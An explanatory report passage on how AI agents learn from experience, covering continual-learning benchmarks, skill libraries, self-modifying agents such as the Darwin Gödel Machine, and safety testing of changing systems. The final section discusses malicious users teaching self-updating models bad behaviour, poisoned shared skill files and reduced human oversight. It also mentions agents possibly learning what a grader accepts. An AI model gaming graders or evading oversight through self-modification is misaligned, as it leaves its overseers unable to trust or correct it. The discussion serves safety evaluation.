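Compositional sequences can overstate the benefit of memory, because real tasks aren't arranged so conveniently. Shu and colleagues often found only small gains from memory on the naive sequences and on tasks held back from learning, and sometimes memory made the agent worse.

A model may also already know what the test expects it to learn. Presenting the work at the AI Engineer conference (2026), Asawa said that genuinely new tasks are hard to construct because the training data includes so much of the internet and of paid work. Asawa also argued that remembering a fact isn't evidence of learning unless it improves later performance.

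Continual Learning Bench deals with this by hiding facts that no model could have read. In one of its six sequences, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names such as `g2_reviews`, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that needs 12 queries at first and 3 once it knows the database would raise its reward from 20% to 80%. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so the agent also has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

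The other sequences include fixing issues in one codebase, forecasting furniture sales, and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Together, all the sequences contain 301 tasks. For each sequence, two or three experts checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

### Which methods learned most

Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times on most sequences. The table shows eight of the twelve systems. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the cost covers one run of all six sequences.

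| How the agent keeps its experience | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in its context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which shortens long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Whole history in its context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
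| Whole history in its context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Notes it writes for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Whole history in its context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

The results for Sonnet 4.6 with notes and for Gemini show why the benchmark needs both measures. Sonnet 4.6 learned a good deal from its notes but scored barely higher than GPT-5.4 did without any memory. Gemini also learned something but scored below that baseline.

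The paper concludes that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Its results support this for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as GPT-5.4 with its full history and gained less than half as much, but not for Mem0, which matched plain history on both gain and cost. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, where the figures differ somewhat from the paper's, Mem0 is ahead of plain history on gain, 22.4% to 18.9%, but the intervals near the top overlap so much that the order there means little.

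Gains also varied widely between sequences, which the averages don't show. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database, but even the top-ranked system learned almost nothing from a series of medical studies, where agents seemed to follow misleading correlations. Across the benchmark, agents often stuck with an early mistake after feedback contradicted it, much as Claude Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets in ARC-AGI-3.

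Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, tested skill libraries more directly. They arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and healthcare, from easy to hard. A model judged which tasks should help with which others, and human reviewers agreed with 89% of a sample of its judgements. After each task the agent received feedback from the grader. On three of the fields, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 worked under three conditions:

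| What the agent kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Its context and feedback | 0.585 |
| Its context, feedback and a skill library | 0.582 |

On average, the library did not improve results. It helped with tasks that required an exact answer, but context alone usually did better on open-ended ones, perhaps because stored procedures led the agent to reuse old solutions. The older GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used it less.

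Some of the gain may come from learning what the grader accepts. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact-answer tasks rose from 0.321 to 0.857, with or without the library. A better grasp of medicine could explain the rise, but so could learning the expected form of the answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

These results don't contradict SimSkill and Skill∞, whose libraries did help. In both, the agent that used the skills wasn't the one that had practiced them, so it had no history to rely on. In Continual Learning Bench and ContinualSkillBench, the same agent does the learning and the later tasks, and the longest sequence has 120 tasks. A library should matter more over months of work, when the history no longer fits in the context.

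### Keeping old abilities

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (October 2026) explains why forgetting lowers an agent's scores so much over a long sequence. It tests the agent at every step on every kind of task it should handle. If there are four kinds and the agent gets 20 points worse at one, its average score falls by 5 points, and the average stays lower at every later step until the agent relearns what it lost.

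Asawa and colleagues measure retention using task sequences in which conditions change partway through. They count gain on the first task after a change, before the agent has any feedback on the new conditions, as stability, and gain on the tasks between changes as plasticity. Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes had the most stability but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

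This kind of stability is about carrying knowledge forward, not whether the agent could still do the old tasks if they came back. Shu and colleagues test whether it can by running it through the same sequence a second time. They also add held-out tasks, since an agent could do well on the second pass just by remembering its answers.

An agent can also forget without any change to its weights. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent whose stored instructions for one kind of repair interfered with others. With one shared memory, the agent averaged 0.008 lower than an agent that never updated its memory. It did 0.055 better than that baseline when it retrieved only instructions from the same kind of repair.

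Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* found a similar effect when developers add tools, skills or specialist helpers to an agent. It adds them in stages and retests the agent on earlier tasks. In the worst case, after more helpers were added, performance fell by 34.7% on tasks the agent had previously solved with the same model.

### Results for newer models

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Continual Learning Bench still had no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so it couldn't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra learns better from experience. Some results hint that a stronger model doesn't automatically learn more. Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 when both kept their full history. In ContinualSkillBench, Opus 4.7 had the best average without experience but gained the least from it. Both differences are modest.

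*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from October, covers somewhat newer models. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and the agent must pass each level to unlock the next. In one task, the agent first compares an old processor design with the latest version and lists the relevant bug fixes. At later levels, it must adapt one of those fixes and write a notice for customers.

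| Model and harness | Levels passed, one try | Levels passed, with feedback and a second try | All five levels passed, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in Hermes-Agent | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |

The paper presents these scores as evidence that continual learning is hard for current agents, but the scores mostly measure capability. No agent repeated the tasks with its memory wiped, and the paper notes that such a run would be needed to assess how much retained knowledge helps. The improvement with feedback is also inconclusive, because the agent got a hint and a second try together.

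The low rate for complete tasks also doesn't show that Opus 5 got steadily worse as the work accumulated, since a pass rate of about 70% at each level is enough to leave few tasks complete after five. With feedback, it passed the first level in 103 of the 120 tasks, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. Of the levels it unlocked after the first, it therefore passed 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. The high rate at level four isn't evidence of learning, because by then only the tasks that suited the model remained.

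The harness made a large difference here too. With feedback, the six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may be better at reusing experience, or it may just be better at the tasks even without experience. Wiping its memory before each task would help distinguish these explanations.

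## How this learning adds to the growth of AI capabilities

A system built on a model with fixed weights can keep getting more capable by adding to its library of skills and tools. Because these files are easy to copy, what one agent works out can help every other copy of it. SkillClaw, for example, sent each night's accepted revisions to all its users' assistants. Records of this work can also help train the next model, as the robots' practice attempts did for π0.7. How much this adds to AI capabilities depends on whether experience gives a system new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do, and on whether each gain makes the next one easier.

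### More reliable, or able to do more?

In *Elicitation or Expansion*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve the harnesses around several models without changing the models' weights. They then ran each model with its old and new harnesses up to 128 times on each task. An agent that solves a task in 3 of 128 attempts can already do it, though unreliably. The researchers call it elicitation when a new harness makes such successes more frequent, and expansion when the agent solves tasks it had never solved in any attempt.

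Most of the gains came from eliciting abilities the model already had. On 100 tasks from LawBench, which included predicting the charges in a legal case, the new harness raised the small model GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on single attempts by about 25 percentage points. But the number of tasks the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56. The larger GPT-OSS-120B, with the old harness, scored 16 points lower on single attempts than the small model with the new harness, but solved 60 tasks at least once.

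The agent's abilities expanded somewhat when it could look things up. One question required finding the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness used its second search to repeat the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the page about the producer, George Litto. The new harness used its second search to look up what the first had found. It reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The model could evidently answer the question once it had the right page, so a better search procedure gave the system an ability it had lacked.

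### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Skill libraries usually leave the agent's own program unchanged, but the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites its own program. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the DGM tests each change on programming tasks instead.

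It starts with one coding agent, which consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a command line and a simple file editor. The system then repeats these steps 80 times:

1. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

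The archive also keeps agents that score poorly. This proved useful because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with the same model. One change let the agent replace specific text instead of overwriting a whole file. Another had it write several solutions and choose the best, which improves results partly by using more computation on each task.

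Part of the measured gain came from fitting the tasks that guided the search. On the 50 tasks used for this from a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements still transferred to another benchmark and another model. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, and when the researchers ran it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with that model.

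Zhang and colleagues expect a better coding agent to be better at improving its own code. To test this, they ran a version in which the original agent made every change, and progress soon levelled off. This is good evidence that one improvement can help produce the next. But the DGM could not change its model or its method of choosing which agents to develop, and one run took about two weeks. Other systems loosen some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, as the earlier Gödel Agent could. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants.

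### Expressing gains as training compute

It is hard to compare a gain of 30 points on one benchmark with a gain of 5 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training that would have had the same effect:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

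Here C is the computing used to train the original model, and C′ is the computing needed to train a model that does as well as the improved one without the improvement.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. The original model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. With the tools, Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, a gain equivalent to multiplying its training computation by more than 20. The extra training used about 0.1% as much computation as the original. Toolformer also had a translation tool but did not noticeably improve at translation, so the gain there was about 1.

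Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5 on at least some benchmarks. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe models from 2023 and earlier. They also leave out some of the computing that the techniques use. The agent LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but it used roughly 80 times as much computing per problem. The measure also doesn't work when a model can't do a task at all without its harness. Davidson and colleagues give playing Minecraft as an example, so they have no figure for Voyager.

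A newer estimate covers reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through problems before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) puts the gain at around 10, with estimates for Claude models ranging from 1 to 100. The figure includes the benefit of letting the models think for longer. It suggests that learning by trial and error can help a lot, but the models learned this way before release, so the estimate doesn't measure the value of learning on the job.

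Results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough comparison between improving a harness and training a larger model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, Qwen3-8B with an improved harness beat Qwen3-32B with the old one on single attempts. If both models trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took about four times as much computing to train, so the improved harness had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 4. But the gain was small at best on hard questions when the models had 128 attempts. The small model solved 71% at least once with the old harness and 71% to 73% with the new ones, while the larger model solved 78%. A single compute-equivalent figure can therefore make a harness look like a full substitute for a larger model when it provides only some of the larger model's abilities.

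### Experience, memory and the pace of change

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that data from agents' own actions will eventually far exceed the human data used in today's systems. They think human data is running out, and that a system trained to please human judges can't discover ideas the judges fail to appreciate. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. They want agents to learn over months or years from measurable results, such as a language student's exam scores.

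A program could check every proof AlphaProof wrote, and few of the systems described in earlier sections had feedback that good. OpenWebRL's small model surpassed the larger model it had imitated, which supports the idea that learning from experience can take a model beyond its demonstrations. But its judge could make mistakes, and π*0.6 needed people to label its attempts. Experience seems most likely to matter more than human data in areas where checking is automatic and takes few resources.

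Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn which measurements matter to each user and adjust its rewards when the user is dissatisfied. Composer's needless questions show how hard this is. Cursor had plenty of signals from its users, but Cursor itself still had to notice the problem and change the reward.

Patel agrees that AI models still need to learn from experience, and in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* he argues that what they learn has to be stored in their weights. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing goes to running models for users, and that almost none of this work improves the models. Yet a model has to be in use to learn how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model tends to make there. He thinks that adding ever more text to the context won't scale, and that compressing experience into the weights helps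 a model generalise.

Patel also sets out the opposing view, which he attributes to the AI companies. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model might learn the same things by holding six months of work in its context. Training on millions of checkable tasks would teach it to learn quickly from that record, without further changes to its weights. Patel doubts this partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that models trained on short contexts may do worse when used with long ones.

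Others expect continued progress to solve the problem. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, according to Transformer, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Google's Titans design is a compromise in which the main model stays frozen while a small memory module changes its weights whenever something surprising happens.

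The results so far partly support both sides. In Continual Learning Bench, keeping the whole history in the context worked as well as or better than most dedicated memory systems, as the long-context view would predict. But the task sequences were much shorter than six months of work. Cursor and AGIBOT have shown that companies can update a model's weights from the use of their products, though each puts what it learns into one shared model, and Cursor was still only considering versions for particular organisations.

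In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan look at what happens after AI capabilities improve. They expect rapid improvement to continue, but think that slower human and organisational change will limit how fast society feels the effects. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is whether institutions can make testing faster. They don't expect the effects to be small. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

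They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their group's first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Learning from experience could widen this gap further, since most of the methods in these cases work best when results can be checked.

### Does the growth compound?

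An agent that adds one useful skill a day grows steadily and will have a hundred after a hundred days. Growth compounds only if each gain makes the next one larger or quicker, as better coding did during at least part of the DGM's run. Skill∞ also improved its own method of writing skills, though the researchers allowed only four revisions. Compounding growth can stop early for several reasons.

An agent that combines skills has more chances to fail. If a job needs ten skills in a row, each works 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The table shows how other conditions would change this rate.

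| Each of the ten steps | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| Works 95% of the time | 60% |
| Works 99% of the time | 90% |
| Works 95% of the time, with a check that catches half of the failures and allows one retry | 77% |
| Works 95% of the time, with a check that catches every failure and allows one retry | 98% |
| Works 95% of the time, but only if the agent picks the right skill, which it does 90% of the time | 21% |

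The rows with checks assume that a check never rejects good work and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Real failures also tend to share causes, which concentrates them in fewer jobs. If an agent misunderstands a request and fails at several steps as a result, those failures all belong to the same job, and more of the other jobs will succeed than the table shows.

The example shows why improving from 95% to 99% on old skills can matter more than adding new ones. Because a long job depends on every step working, the reliability gains that Kim and colleagues found are also more valuable than they first appear. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that suggests that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

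The last row of the table covers crowded skill libraries. Each new skill is one more that the agent might choose by mistake, as in the overgrown libraries that Li's survey describes. Loading a skill's full text only on request saves context space, but the agent still has to choose the right skill. A growing library therefore needs better search and regular pruning, or new skills will make the old ones harder to use.

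Slow feedback also limits how fast improvements compound. If every round of learning improved a system by 1%, a hundred rounds would make it about 2.7 times as good. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, a hundred rounds would take three weeks. An agent learning to run clinical trials or win elections might get only one round a year, so it would need a century. The 1% is only an illustration, and nothing suggests that Composer improves at that rate. Silver and Sutton themselves say that the time physical trials take could act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

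Running many copies of an agent helps only partly, because a thousand agents can try a thousand approaches at once but can't shorten a trial that has to last a year. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

### When a new model replaces the old skills

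When an agent switches to a new model, it may no longer need much of what it has accumulated. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. With Claude Opus 4.5, the minimal mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8%, and the much more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6%. Switching models later raised scores by more than the older model's best harness did, and by more than the harness the DGM produced in two weeks.

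*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers a hypothesis to explain this. Developers now use post-training to teach models to work as coding agents, so the models learn to decide what to try next, recover from a failed step and stop when the result is good enough. Earlier harnesses had to supply these habits. If the hypothesis is right, the benefit of a basic coding harness over a plain chat interface should depend more on how much of this training a model has had than on its size.

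Old skills lose their value at different rates. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that elaborate harnesses helped stronger models less with repairing bugs, but could help them more with open-ended work, such as writing a whole program. Weaker models couldn't make good use of the extra features. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 still gained 18 points from skills that people had chosen. A new model probably makes general advice on how to work unnecessary first. Facts it has no way of knowing, such as the name of a table in a company's database, should stay useful until the company changes them.

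Experience may therefore give each model a boost that is partly lost when the next model arrives. Some of the boost can carry over through training data, as it did from the specialised robots to π0.7. Records of what agents did stay useful longer than many of the skills the agents wrote, because developers can train later models on the same records.

### Safety tests for a system that keeps changing

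A safety test at release covers a model, its harness and the skills it has that day, so the results may describe a different system from the one in use six months later. By then, the same model may have hundreds of new skills, tools it found on the web and detailed notes about its users' computers. If the developer also trains it on data from its use, its weights will have changed too.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer". If evaluators would consider a model dangerous once it could complete 60% of a set of hazardous tasks, and they expected later improvements to add up to 15 points, they would require protective measures once it could complete 45%. The right size for the buffer is hard to choose because gains on particular tasks can be much larger than the average. In SkillsBench, one skill raised agents' success rate on the hedge-fund task from zero to about two-thirds,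 which a 15-point buffer would not have covered. Evaluators therefore also need to test models with the best skills and tools they can find for the hazardous task.

Evaluators could get an early indication of what experience might add by having an agent attempt the same task many times at release. If later learning mostly makes rare successes common, an evaluator who sees two successes in 100 attempts at a hazardous task has reason to expect the agent to succeed more often after further learning. This test would miss abilities that depend on new information or tools, such as the search that found George Litto.

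Testing the model by itself can also underestimate the system. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), researchers trained one model while its tools and the automatic steps in its harness evolved, and another with the original harness. Switching to the evolved harness at test time raised the first model's SWE-bench Verified score by 4.8 points and the second's by 2.0. A model that has learned to work with particular tools should be tested with them, and a major change of tools is a reason to test it again.

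Some developers already check systems as they change. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, though the tests it describes measure product quality rather than dangerous abilities. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM in isolated environments with time limits, monitored its changes and kept a record of every agent's ancestry, so people could trace when a change appeared and return to an earlier version. They found no harmful behaviour, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could make unsafe behaviour worse from one generation to the next.

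Keeping the weights frozen has a safety advantage. As Transformer points out, if a model updated itself after every conversation, malicious users could teach it to behave badly. Shared skill libraries have a similar weakness, because one bad file can reach many agents, but people can read the file and delete it. Silver and Sutton expect people to have fewer chances to step in when agents pursue long-term goals on their own. They also think such agents could notice that people are unhappy and correct themselves, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

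Rules based on the computing used for training would miss much of this growth. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied needed less than 1% of the original training compute, and writing a skill file needs no training at all. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, cites the tenfold gain from reasoning training when discussing such rules. Many people and companies can also add skills to a model without involving its developer. The developer's tests at release can't cover every combination of added skills, so whoever gives an agent new tools or lets it keep learning would have to do some of the testing.
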